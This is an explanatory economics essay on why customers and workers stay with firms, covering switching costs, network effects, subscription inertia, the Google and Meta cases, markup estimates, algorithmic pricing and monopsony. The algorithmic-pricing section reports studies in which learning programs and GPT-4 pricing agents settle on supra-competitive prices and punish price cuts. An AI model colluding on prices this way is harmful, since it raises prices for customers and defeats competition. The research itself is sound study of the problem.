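| Leaving costs £30, fierce contest at the start | £20 | £80 | £100 |
| No discount at the start | £50 | £80 | £130 |
| Price fixed, quality falls | £40 | £50, plus £30 of lost quality | £120 |
| Household stays while others move | £42.50 | £72.50 | £115 |

In January 2022 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority banned home and motor insurers from charging customers more to renew than they would charge new customers. In the example, the same ban would help the households that stay, but those that switch would lose their discount.

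### How a market tips to one firm

Other people's choices can also make it hard to leave. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Phones are an example. The effect can also be indirect, as when a popular operating system attracts more software.

The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in 1985 that what people expect then becomes very important. If everyone expects a network to succeed, they join it, and so it does. Suppose 100 people each use one of two free messaging apps:

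value of app A = 10 + 0.1 × number of people on A

value of app B = 14 + 0.1 × number of people on B

If 100 people are choosing between two messaging apps, A and B, they can all end up on the worse one. B has better features and would be worth 24 to each person if everyone used it. But when 80 people are on A and 20 are on B, A is worth 18 to each user and B is worth 16, so newcomers choose A and B's users start to leave. Whenever more than 70 people use A, everyone ends up on it, and it is worth 20 to each of them. The first person to go back to B would get only 14. Unlike people in the TikTok trap, these people are glad to have the kind of app they are using.

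Early events can therefore have lasting effects. For example, the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard survived even though a better layout was available. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the details. Klemperer thinks the market was a poor test either way, because nothing could have persuaded early typists to wait for a better keyboard.

A company can even keep a market just because people think it could beat its rivals. Klemperer, drawing on work by Katz and Shapiro, gives Microsoft as an example. If everyone believes Microsoft could make the best product and win back any customers it lost, they may all keep choosing it, and it may never bother to make the best product.

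If the apps are connected so that A's users can exchange messages with B's, both apps reach all 100 people, so A is worth 20 and B is worth 24. A then has to improve or lose its users. In Katz and Shapiro's model, companies with large networks therefore tend to oppose compatibility, while those with small networks favour it. Email services are connected in this way, so people can write to each other whichever provider they use.

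Being able to use both apps also makes it easier for customers to leave. Someone who keeps A and adds B can still reach everyone, so the only drawback is the trouble of running a second app. Once 60 people have added B, it is worth 20, as much as A, even to someone who uses no other app. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) group using several services, or "multi-homing", with converters that translate between products as one route to compatibility. The other three are agreeing on a standard, following a leader, and letting each user choose separately.

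### Subscriptions people forget

Some customers could leave at any time but forget to. When a payment card expires or goes missing, a subscriber usually has to give the seller new card details, so doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) studied these card changes at ten popular American subscription services between 2017 and 2021. About 2% of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8% a month around the time a card changed.

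The researchers checked whether people had moved their subscriptions to another card. Spending on the new cards soon recovered almost fully, and spending on groceries and petrol recovered completely, which suggests most people had not switched to another card.

Einav and colleagues then estimated how long people would stay if they thought about the subscription every month. In their model, the average subscriber thought about it in 18% of months. Forgetfulness raised sellers' revenue by 87% on average, with a range from 14% for one service to 230% for another. At the service that gained most, the average subscription would have lasted 3.9 months instead of 14.2 if subscribers had thought about it every month.

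A second model, in which people remember but find cancelling a nuisance, put the average increase at 120%. The data fit both models. The estimates also treat the original set of subscribers as fixed, but a European newspaper experiment found that fewer people sign up when a subscription renews automatically, so some people anticipate the problem.

Strulov-Shlain concludes in *Discussion* that much of these sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers. That is probably right for the services with the largest drops. But entering a new card number is a nuisance too, so some people may have lost a subscription they still wanted. About a fifth of the accounts that stopped for at least two months eventually restarted.

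### Staying in the wrong health plan

The economist Benjamin Handel found similar inertia where much more money was at stake. In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013), he studied a large American employer that changed its health plans and made all its staff choose again. In later years, anyone who did nothing kept the same plan, even though prices changed a lot. For some employees, one plan became worse than another no matter how much care they needed, yet most of those who had it stayed. Handel estimated that the average employee acted as if changing plans cost about $2,000.

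Handel also found that helping people switch could backfire. With less inertia, employees would choose better plans at current prices. But healthier people would leave the most generous plan, making it more expensive for the rest, as in Akerlof's insurance example. He estimated that the harm from this would outweigh the benefit of better choices. His result applies to markets where a customer's health affects the seller's costs, so it doesn't justify making broadband hard to cancel.

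### Keeping a phone number

Before May 1993, an American business lost its toll-free 800 number if it changed phone companies. Then regulators made the numbers portable, and Brian Viard found in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007) that AT&T's toll-free prices fell as a result. Mobile numbers became portable a decade later, and Minjung Park found in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011) that prices fell by about 1% on plans with the fewest minutes and about 7% on those with the most.

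In the simplest broadband example, removing the £30 cost would leave the two-year total at £100. But the phone studies suggest that real customers had not been getting all the money back through cheap introductory offers. Phone prices were also changing for other reasons, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's.

### Paying people to try Bing

Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches. It says competition is "only a click away", while its critics point out that it pays about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tested why people stay with Google (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026). They recruited 2,354 desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google, and recorded their searches through a browser extension.

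| What the researchers did | What Google users did |
|---|---|
| Asked them to pick a search engine and helped them set it up | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Paid $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to pick | 58% took the money, and 33% of those kept Bing |
| Paid $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 81% took the money, and 46% of those were still on Bing two months later |

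The first group did not have to remember to switch or work out how, so almost all of them at least thought they preferred Google. The second group made the same choice after using Bing, and many more of them chose Bing. Of those who stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it, so the change reflects both learning and habit.

In the third group, 38% of those who kept using Bing said they preferred it, but 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users pay no attention to which search engine they use, and that the effort of switching hardly matters on a desktop computer.

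They also estimate that if everyone paid attention and knew how good both search engines were, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. Consumers would gain only about $6 each a year, because many of them don't care much which one they use. A screen that asked people to choose a search engine when they installed Google's Chrome browser would add only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share, since most people would still choose Google without having tried Bing.

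Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 points to its share but cost consumers $73 each a year, because many who strongly prefer Google would fail to switch back. A better option might be to make Bing the default for a while and then ask people to choose. The researchers estimate that this would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave consumers about as well off as before.

The experiment is strong evidence that many people have never properly compared the two. But it covered only desktop computers, and switching may be harder on phones. The participants were also paid survey takers, who may respond to $10 more than other people would.

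### Google and Meta in court

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in web search and in the text ads beside the results. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) still allows Google to pay for default status, but each deal, including those for its AI chatbots, must end within a year. Google must also share some of its data with qualified rivals and supply them with search results while they build their own. According to the ABA Journal, the measures last six years.

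The remedies in the Google antitrust case took effect on 3 February 2026. In May, MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported that Google had not yet had to share any data because officials were still working out the details. Allcott and colleagues expect shared data to make little difference. They estimate that if Bing had all of Google's data, the share of its results that people click on would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8%, though they call this part of their work more speculative.

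Both sides have appealed. In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice argues that Mehta never properly decided whether a ban on payments for default status was necessary. Google says it won by competing on the merits. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026. On Allcott and colleagues' evidence, a payment ban would help rivals mainly if browsers and phone makers then chose a different default. If they kept Google because most users like it, few people would try another search engine.

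The Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta also depended on whether users had alternatives. The commission argued that Meta had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in social networks for friends and family. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the commission had not proved Meta still had a monopoly, because people now use Facebook and Instagram mostly to watch videos and see other posts from strangers, which they can also do on TikTok and YouTube. The commission appealed in January 2026.

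In September 2026, another judge declined to break up Google's advertising technology business. American agencies had by then tried three times to break up big technology companies and failed each time, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The Amazon and Apple cases had yet to go to trial.

### Rules that make leaving easier

In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle the Federal Trade Commission's claim that the company had signed people up for Prime subscriptions without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, but it had to offer a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to leave.

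The commission had also written a "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024, which would have made most subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to take effect, because the commission had skipped a required analysis of costs and benefits. The commission started again in early 2026. It can still use an older law on online subscriptions, as it did against Amazon. Some states also have stricter rules.

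A simple cancel button helps people who want to leave, but not those who have forgotten they are paying. Einav and colleagues think forgetting is probably the bigger problem. They estimate that asking subscribers every six months whether they want to continue would remove 45% of the extra revenue sellers earn because subscribers forget.

The European Union has gone further with its Digital Markets Act, which since March 2024 has required the largest technology companies to let users take their data elsewhere and unsubscribe easily, and to show them screens for choosing a browser and search engine. Allcott and colleagues cite a study that found only small effects from an earlier European search-engine choice screen, which is consistent with their own experiment.

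The act's requirement that big messaging services connect with smaller ones could do more, since it addresses the network effect itself. WhatsApp began connecting with two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket, in Europe in November 2025. But users have to turn the feature on, and a small app gains little if most WhatsApp users never do.

### Giants that lost their customers

Dominant firms do sometimes lose their position. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, wants much tougher measures against Google but accepts that it beat AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos by building a better search engine. Its early users could try it in seconds, and it didn't matter to them what their friends used. Network effects can also be overcome. Myspace was the largest American social network until Facebook overtook it around 2009, although people had to persuade their friends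 to move.

TikTok took users' time from Facebook without needing their friends to join too, because it shows people videos by strangers. Schumpeter thought this kind of competition mattered most.

Many customers also stay because they like what they have. When Allcott and colleagues asked Bing users to choose a search engine, 14% moved to Google. About a quarter of Google users stayed with Google even when offered $25 to switch for two weeks. A rule that pushed all these people to another search engine would leave many of them worse off.

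People can be right to prefer Google and still get worse results than they would if Google worried more about losing them. Google's internal experiments suggested that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing significant revenue. Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of Bing's results for some users, who noticed that the results were worse, but there was no clear sign that more of them left. The test was too small to rule out a loss of up to nine percentage points.

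## Whether competition still holds prices down

Customers gain little from being free to leave a seller if every rival charges just as much. Competition is supposed to push prices towards marginal cost, so economists look at rising markups of price over marginal cost as a possible sign that competition has weakened. Most firms don't reveal their marginal costs, and most large datasets don't include their prices, so economists have to infer markups from company accounts. Their estimates differ widely.

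### Inferring a markup from the accounts

The usual method goes back to work by the economist Robert Hall in the 1980s. It uses an input's output elasticity, which is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more of that input:

markup = output elasticity / input's share of revenue

Suppose a bakery takes in £1,000 a day and spends £700 of it, a share of 0.70, on flour, energy and labour. Using 1% more of these inputs costs £7 and produces 0.85% more bread, which is worth £8.50 at the current price. The markup is £8.50 divided by £7, or 1.21. If the bakery later spends only £530 to take in the same £1,000, the share falls to 0.53. Using 1% more inputs then costs £5.30 and still produces bread worth £8.50, so the markup rises to 1.60.

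This method works only for inputs that the firm can adjust freely and buys at a price it can't influence. It requires no information about customers or rivals, so economists can apply it to thousands of firms at once.

The weak point is the elasticity of 0.85. Suppose the bakery's costs fell because it bought an automatic oven that does some of the bakers' work. Using 1% more flour and labour might then produce only 0.64% more bread, and 0.64 divided by 0.53 is 1.21, so the markup hasn't changed. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) calls the markup a residual because a change in technology that an economist misses shows up in the estimate as a change in market power.

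### Did American markups rise?

The best-known estimate, from De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger's *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), is that the average markup of American public companies rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The median didn't change. The average rose because markups at the top became much higher and firms with high markups gained market share.

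One dispute is about which costs to count. De Loecker and colleagues used the cost of goods sold, an accounting category that covers materials and most labour but not marketing or management. Traina (2018), in *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?*, argued that these other expenses were a growing share of what firms spend to produce and sell. When he included them, the markup rose only from 1.15 in 1950 to 1.17 in 2016. Marketing probably belongs in marginal cost if a firm has to do more of it to sell more, but the chief executive's salary probably doesn't. De Loecker and colleagues also treated marketing and management as a separate overhead, and the markup still rose steeply, from 0.98 in 1980 to 1.32. But a markup of 0.98 would mean that the average firm was selling below marginal cost, which is hard to believe.

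In theory, economists should get the same markup whichever freely adjustable input they calculate it from. Fernald and colleagues describe a test by the economist Devesh Raval, who found that markups in American manufacturing almost doubled between 1970 and 2010 when he calculated them from labour, but fell by half when he used materials. At least one result must be wrong. Machines that replace workers would raise the labour-based figure, and so would employers' power to hold down wages.

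Estimates of markups also depend on how much researchers allow technology to differ between firms. Lucia Foster and colleagues found rising markups when they assumed that all factories in a broad industry shared one technology, but no rise when they assumed this only within narrower industries. Mert Demirer found a much smaller rise after allowing for technology that makes workers more productive.

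Bond, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Some unpleasant markup arithmetic*, raised a more basic objection. Researchers usually know a firm's revenue but not how much it produced, so they may measure how revenue responds to inputs instead of how output does. Dividing that response by the inputs' share of revenue gives a markup of 1 for any firm that maximises profit, whatever its true markup is. Suppose the bakery's elasticity of demand is 5, so its markup is 1.25 and its inputs take 0.68 of revenue. Using 1% more inputs produces 0.85% more bread, but the baker has to cut his price by 0.17% to sell it, so revenue rises by only 0.68%. Dividing 0.68 by 0.68 gives 1. If the elasticity of demand is 2, the true markup is 2, but the revenue response and the input share both fall to 0.425, so the calculation still gives 1.

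De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Markup Estimation*, replied that the usual statistical methods don't measure exactly this response of revenue. They agreed that revenue data give the wrong average markup, but argued that the data can still track changes in markups. In French manufacturing, where they also had price data, changes in markups estimated from revenue had a correlation of 0.80 with changes estimated from quantities. That is good support for using revenue data to study trends, provided that the firms being compared have similar technology, so it doesn't help with the example of the automatic oven.

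The newest dispute is about missing data. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment on De Loecker and colleagues' paper, reported that the paper's code had dropped 27% of the available observations, which the paper didn't mention. Most of the excluded firms had not listed their marketing and management expenses separately, and these firms tended to have lower markups. With all the data restored, the average markup still reached a similar level in 2016, but almost all of the rise came from finance and insurance.

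Much of the rise in estimated markups in finance came from accounting. The data count the interest a financial firm receives as revenue, but the cost of goods sold usually excludes the interest it pays. By this method, the estimated markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae rose from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average markup across the economy rose only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35.

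De Loecker and colleagues answered that a few small drug companies with high costs and almost no sales had distorted the new results. Benkard and colleagues then excluded the whole drug industry, and the results barely changed.

| US estimate | Period | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Loecker and colleagues, public companies | 1980–2016 | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| Traina, counting marketing and management | 1950–2016 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
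| Foster and colleagues, factories in narrow industries | 1977–2012 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Demirer, manufacturing with changing technology | 1961–2018 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| Benkard and colleagues, without finance and insurance | mid-1980s–2016 | just under 1.30 | about 1.35 |

De Loecker and Eeckhout, in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, still hold that markups have risen in the United States and around the world, and that output elasticities have not. But the estimate of a large rise depended heavily on omitting some data, and that omission is not a matter of opinion about methods. A modest rise in the average markup now looks more likely. The shift of sales towards firms with high markups is better established, because Benkard and colleagues found it too.

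### Checking against the whole economy

A large rise in markups should also reduce workers' share of income if technology stays the same. Basu (2019), in *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?*, calculated that a markup rise of only about 7% would explain the whole fall in American workers' share since 1980, after correcting for errors in measuring self-employment. De Loecker and colleagues estimated that markups rose by 33%. For both figures to be right, labour would need to have become much more important in production, just as many firms were automating.

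The economist Chad Syverson made a similar point about prices, which Conlon, Miller and colleagues, in *Rising Markups, Rising Prices?*, put as a formula:

change in price ≈ change in markup + change in marginal cost

A 33% rise in the ratio of price to marginal cost over 36 years would mean that prices rose about 0.8% a year faster than marginal costs. Yet American inflation was much lower in 2016 than in 1980. Both can be true only if marginal cost growth slowed even more than inflation did.

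Profits provide another check. Fernald and colleagues give a formula that connects them to markups:

markup = (average cost / marginal cost) / (1 − profit share of revenue)

De Loecker and colleagues found that the average profit rate rose from 1% of sales in 1980 to 8% in 2016. A single firm with their average markups and profit rates would have had an average cost 20% above marginal cost in 1980 and 48% above it in 2016. If that gap had stayed at 20%, a profit rate of 8% would go with a markup of only 1.30. So even if their 2016 markup estimate of 1.61 is right, most of the increase in markups paid for overheads such as research, software and head offices, not for higher profits.

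### Why markups might have risen

In *The Great Reversal* (2019), the economist Thomas Philippon argues that weaker competition has raised prices in the United States. He says American companies lobbied successfully against antitrust enforcement and for rules that keep new firms out. He points to phone and broadband service, which became cheaper in Europe than in the United States after European regulators made it easier for new firms to enter.

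David Autor and colleagues proposed a more optimistic explanation for rising markups in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). If customers become better at finding good deals, the most efficient firms win more business. Suppose a bakery makes a loaf for £2.08 and sells it for £2.50, a markup of 1.2, while a chain makes one for £1.50 and sells it for £2.40, a markup of 1.6. When the chain's share of sales grows from 20% to 50%, the average markup rises from 1.28 to 1.40, even though neither seller has raised its price. Customers who switched to the chain save 10p a loaf.

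If weaker competition were the main cause, existing firms should have raised their markups. Benkard and colleagues found that, outside finance, markups within existing firms fell on average, while sales moved to firms with higher markups. That fits the superstar explanation better, although some of the high-markup firms' growth may have been in industries where competition was always weak. Both explanations can also be true at different times. For example, a chain may win customers with cheap bread, then raise its price once the corner bakeries have closed.

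Döpper, MacKay and colleagues (2024), in *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences*, estimated markups from the prices and quantities of products sold in American shops instead of from company accounts. By their estimate, markups rose by about 30% between 2006 and 2019, mostly because marginal costs fell while inflation-adjusted prices rose only slightly. Shoppers also became less sensitive to price. These estimates avoid the problems with accounting data, but they depend on the assumption that firms set prices to maximise profit, and they cover only consumer products.

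### One chain in every town

A few large companies now make a bigger share of national sales in many American industries, which supports Philippon's argument. But Sablik and Trachter (2019) caution in *Are Markets Becoming Less Competitive?* that concentration isn't the same as market power. Concentration can also rise nationally while falling in the places where people shop.

Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one bakery, and nobody leaves town to buy bread. Each bakery has 10% of national sales and all the sales in its own town. A chain then opens a shop in every town and takes half the customers. Its national share is 50%, so the country's bread industry looks far more concentrated, but every customer now has two bakeries to choose from.

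Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding up the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. In this example, the national figure rises from 1,000 to 2,750, while the local figure falls from 10,000 to 5,000. If the chain then drives out the old bakeries, both figures rise to 10,000.

Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter reported in 2021 that national concentration had risen while local concentration had fallen in many American industries, and that local concentration fell when a leading national firm opened a branch. Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo used more detailed retail sales records and found that local concentration had risen too, though less than national concentration. The pattern is plausible but may not hold for shops. The right area to measure also depends on the product, since most people buy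 bread near home but can order a printer from anywhere.

Critics of the optimistic view think it overlooks what customers can see. The Sling's *A Celebration of Concentration* responds to two economists who doubt that competition has declined. It notes that American airline passengers typically have only two alternatives on a route. Averages for the whole economy can hide such markets.

### What a markup reveals about service

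A firm's markup can rise without leaving its customers worse off than before. Suppose the corner baker's marginal cost falls from £2 to £1.54 a loaf and he still charges £2.50. His markup rises by 30%, from 1.25 to 1.62, but customers still pay the same price for the same loaf.

By Lerner's formula, a markup of 1.62 means that the elasticity of demand has fallen from 5 to about 2.6. If customers were still as sensitive to price as before, the baker would now charge them £1.92, which is 58p less than he does. He is keeping a saving that, on Nordhaus's figures, rivals would usually force him to pass on. Whether that is a failure of competition depends on why customers became less sensitive to price. They may have fewer bakeries to choose from, or they may be richer and no longer care about 58p.

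Rising prices alone don't show that firms are exploiting their customers more. Paul Grieco, Charles Murry and Ali Yurukoglu studied American cars from 1980 to 2018 and found that prices rose faster than inflation while markups fell substantially. Cars had become much better, and buyers got a larger share of the gains from trade.

High markups can also pay for things customers want, such as software with a high up-front cost or, in Klein and Leffler's account, kettles as good as the seller promised. But as Basu points out, a markup does some harm even when the firm makes no profit.

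### When software sets the price

Competing firms earn more if they all keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the others. Suppose two bakeries split 100 customers a day equally, and each customer buys one loaf, which costs £2 to make. If both bakeries charge £4, each earns £100 a day. If one baker cuts his price to £3.90, he wins all the customers and earns £190 a day. When his rival notices, they both drop to £2.50 for a week and earn £25 a day each, then go back to £4.

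If the bakers work ten-hour days and the rival takes a week to notice the price cut, the first baker gains £630 and then loses £525 in the price war, so undercutting pays. If the rival uses software that detects the cut within an hour, the first baker gains only £9 before losing the £525. Fast software can therefore keep prices high even if the bakers never speak to each other.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested whether pricing programs could learn to collude on their own. In their simulation, each program started with no information about the market and learned from what different prices earned. The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. But learning took hundreds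 of thousands of rounds, which would be impractical for most real businesses.

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer showed in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that language models don't need this training. They told copies of GPT-4, a model now several generations old, to set prices for competing firms and earn as much as possible in the long run. Prices quickly settled above the competitive level, and the models' written plans suggested that avoiding price wars was part of the reason. Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices, which were lower when the researchers reminded the models that a lower price usually brings in more sales.

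The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In a 2020 paper, Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how often and how quickly they adjusted their prices. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. Margins didn't rise at stations without local competitors.

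That last result matters because software that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations with no rivals. Margins also took about a year to start rising, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. The main weakness is that the researchers had to guess which stations used the software, although wrong guesses would probably have made the effect look smaller.

Antitrust law has trouble with such cases. American law bans agreements to fix prices, not high prices themselves, and when two programs learn separately to avoid a price war, it isn't clear that there is an agreement. A case is easier to bring when competitors share software and data. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents and leases, which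 it used to advise their competitors.

RealPage denied wrongdoing. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar its software from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and any private data used to train the software would have to be at least a year old. These limits would make it harder for landlords to coordinate through RealPage, but wouldn't stop separate programs from using public listings to learn to keep rents high.

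Pricing software can also help customers. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that rents in American apartment buildings using it rose more than in other buildings when demand was strong, but fell more when demand was weak, which left fewer apartments empty. They also found signs that rents were higher where more buildings used the software.

### A different price for each customer

Software can also set a separate price for each customer. Suppose a loaf costs £2 to make, and three customers would pay up to £5, £4 and £3. A baker who has to charge everyone the same price makes the most profit at £4. He sells two loaves for a profit of £4, and the first customer gets a surplus of £1 because he would have paid £5. If the baker knows what each customer would pay, he charges them £5, £4 and £3 and makes a profit of £6. The third customer now gets a loaf, but none of the three gets any surplus.

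A rival changes this result. Suppose the first customer thinks this baker's loaf is worth only 50p more than the one next door, and the baker next door also has costs of £2. The rival would go as low as £2 to win her, so her own baker can't charge her more than £2.50, even if he knows she would pay £5. Tailored prices let both bakers compete for each customer separately, and she may pay less than if everyone paid the same. Tailored prices pose the greatest risk to customers who have no other seller to buy from or don't look for one.

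In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested tailored prices on business customers of ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website. They estimated that tailoring would raise the company's profit by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less, but customers as a group would lose because the company would charge a minority much more. Tailored pricing charges more to the customers who are willing to pay more. Here those customers were businesses, but with medicines they might be the sickest patients.

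Customers can't easily tell whether a price is tailored to them. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and other groups found that shoppers on Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, saw different prices for the same item in the same shop at the same time. The company said the differences came from random tests, not personal data, and stopped the tests soon afterwards. Since November 2025, a New York law has required sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The notice doesn't show what other people are paying, so customers still have to shop around to find out whether they are getting a bargain.

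## Whether workers and investors can discipline firms

A worker who dislikes her pay can't switch employers as easily as a shopper can switch stores, because finding another job may take months. Employers still have to compete for staff, and in the optimistic view of markets, this competition keeps wages fair and workplaces decent. How well this works depends on how many workers would leave over a small difference in pay.

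### Why an employer can underpay

The British economist Joan Robinson brought the word "monopsony" into economics in 1933. It describes the power an employer has over pay when workers have few other places to work. The clearest example is a town with one hospital, where a nurse who wants to work at another hospital has to move. But an employer can have the same power in a large city, because workers hear about better jobs only occasionally and applying for them takes time. Many workers also misjudge what they could earn elsewhere. Simon Jäger and colleagues reported in *Worker Beliefs about Outside Options* (2024) that German workers whose pay would change by 10% if they changed employers expected a change of only about 1%.

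People also want different things from a job. One bakery assistant stays because the shop is near her son's school, and another because she likes finishing at noon. Neither would leave for an extra 20p an hour, so the baker can pay both of them a little less than their work is worth to him.

All this affects a single number, the elasticity of a firm's labour supply. If e is the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows when it raises pay by 1%, the most profitable wage is:

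wage = revenue added by the worker × e / (1 + e)

Suppose a chain of bakeries employs 100 people at £12.80 an hour and e is 4. To recruit one more person, it has to raise pay by 0.25%, or 3.2p an hour. Because it pays everyone the same rate, the raise costs £3.20 an hour for the existing staff on top of the new worker's £12.80. The new worker therefore costs £16 an hour, and the chain stops hiring when another worker would add less than that. Its workers are paid 80% of what the last one hired adds.

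| e | Worker's share of the revenue she adds | Wage if she adds £16 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | £1.45 |
| 1 | 50% | £8.00 |
| 2 | 67% | £10.67 |
| 4 | 80% | £12.80 |
| 10 | 91% | £14.55 |

As with Lerner's baker, some of the harm falls on people who never appear in the accounts. Someone who would add £15 an hour and is willing to work for £13 doesn't get a job, because hiring her would mean paying everyone else more. The chain doesn't keep the whole £3.20 as profit, since it also has to pay for recruitment, training and rent.

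### How large the gap is

Estimates of e range from almost zero to values so high that monopsony hardly matters. The lowest come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) analysed a large set of tasks from the site and five experiments that had varied pay at random. Both methods gave an e of about 0.1, so an employer who cut the pay for a task by 10% would lose only about 1% of the workers.

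Taken literally, the formula then implies that workers get 9% of the value of their work. That is hard to believe, because the formula assumes that the people who post tasks pay as little as is profitable, and some of them are researchers who may pay what seems fair. But the low response is well established, since it appears in both the experiments and the other data. It is also surprising, because these workers can switch to thousands of other tasks with a click.

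*Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein, 2022) estimates that a worker in an American factory gets 65 cents of each extra dollar she generates, which corresponds to an e of about 1.9. The gap between pay and revenue narrowed from the late 1970s to the early 2000s and has grown sharply since. The paper's method is related to the one for estimating markups from company accounts, and with both methods new technology can look like market power.

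Estimates of e depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Some measure how many people join or leave when a firm changes its pay. Others measure how much pay changes when a firm grows or shrinks. Sokolova and Sorensen (2021), in *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, collected 1,320 estimates from 53 studies and found that the first approach gives much lower values of e, which imply much more monopsony. They suggest that labour market institutions may hold back much of employers' power. For example, if a union agreement fixes pay, a growing firm may hire more people at the same wage, which looks like fierce competition even if its staff would be slow to leave. The high estimates may therefore reflect the power employers use, while the low ones may be closer to all the power they have.

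Lamadon, Mogstad and Setzler (2022), in *Imperfect Competition, Compensating Differentials, and Rent Sharing in the US Labor Market*, combined the tax records of American businesses and workers from 2001 to 2015. In their model, employers have power over pay because workers have different tastes in jobs. They estimated that the average worker would give up about 13% of her pay to stay with her current employer. In the same way, the baker can underpay the assistant who lives near the bakery because she likes working there, but for the same reason she is better off than someone who earns the same and hates the job.

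*Employer Consolidation and Wages* (Prager and Schmitt, 2021) found that pay grew more slowly after a hospital merger only if the merger greatly increased concentration among employers and the workers had industry-specific skills. In the 2019 version, annual pay growth after such mergers was 1.1 percentage points lower for skilled non-medical staff and 1.7 points lower for nurses and pharmacy workers. The study found no clear effect on workers such as cleaners and cafeteria staff, who can work in a hotel instead. Pay growth also did not slow when hospitals in different areas merged, so the slowdown is unlikely to come from something other than reduced competition for workers, such as new management.

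The slowdown in wage growth was smaller where unions were strong. Microeconomic Insights' *Competitive labor markets boost wage growth* also reports that the mergers did not seem to reduce employment, which they would have done if hospitals were holding down pay by hiring fewer people. Nurses may instead have less bargaining power when the other hospital in town has the same owner.

Taken together, this evidence makes it very likely that many employers can pay noticeably less than they would under perfect competition. How much less is uncertain, and any single figure for a whole economy is probably too precise.

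### Contracts against leaving

Some employers use contracts to limit their workers' choices. A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining or starting a rival business for some time after she leaves. It works like a switching cost, and often like a shrouded attribute too, because many people first see the clause after accepting the job.

Rollins, one of the largest pest-control companies in the United States, imposed non-competes on nearly all its employees, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The clauses typically barred people from working in pest control for two years, often anywhere within 75 miles of one of the company's more than 700 locations. The FTC alleged that Rollins had sent former employees hundreds of threatening letters and taken some to court. In June 2026 the commission made Rollins stop enforcing the clauses against more than 18,000 people.

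Employers have a reasonable argument for some of these clauses. A firm that teaches an engineer its secrets, or pays for months of training, loses much of the benefit if a rival hires her away, so without protection it may offer less training. Someone who understands the clause can also ask for more money before she signs. But a firm can often protect itself in narrower ways. When Washington state banned non-competes, *Washington Bans Nearly All Noncompete Agreements* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, warned employers about theft of intellectual property and advised them to strengthen agreements that protect confidential information and stop former staff from poaching clients.

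Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2025), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, found that where American states enforced non-competes more strictly, people earned less and changed jobs less often, especially in the kinds of work where the clauses are common. The lower pay suggests that workers don't get enough in return for signing. Workers were also less able to use a tight labour market to get a raise. People in neighbouring states lost too, although they had no say in these contracts. One likely reason is that firms whose staff can't leave have fewer vacancies for them.

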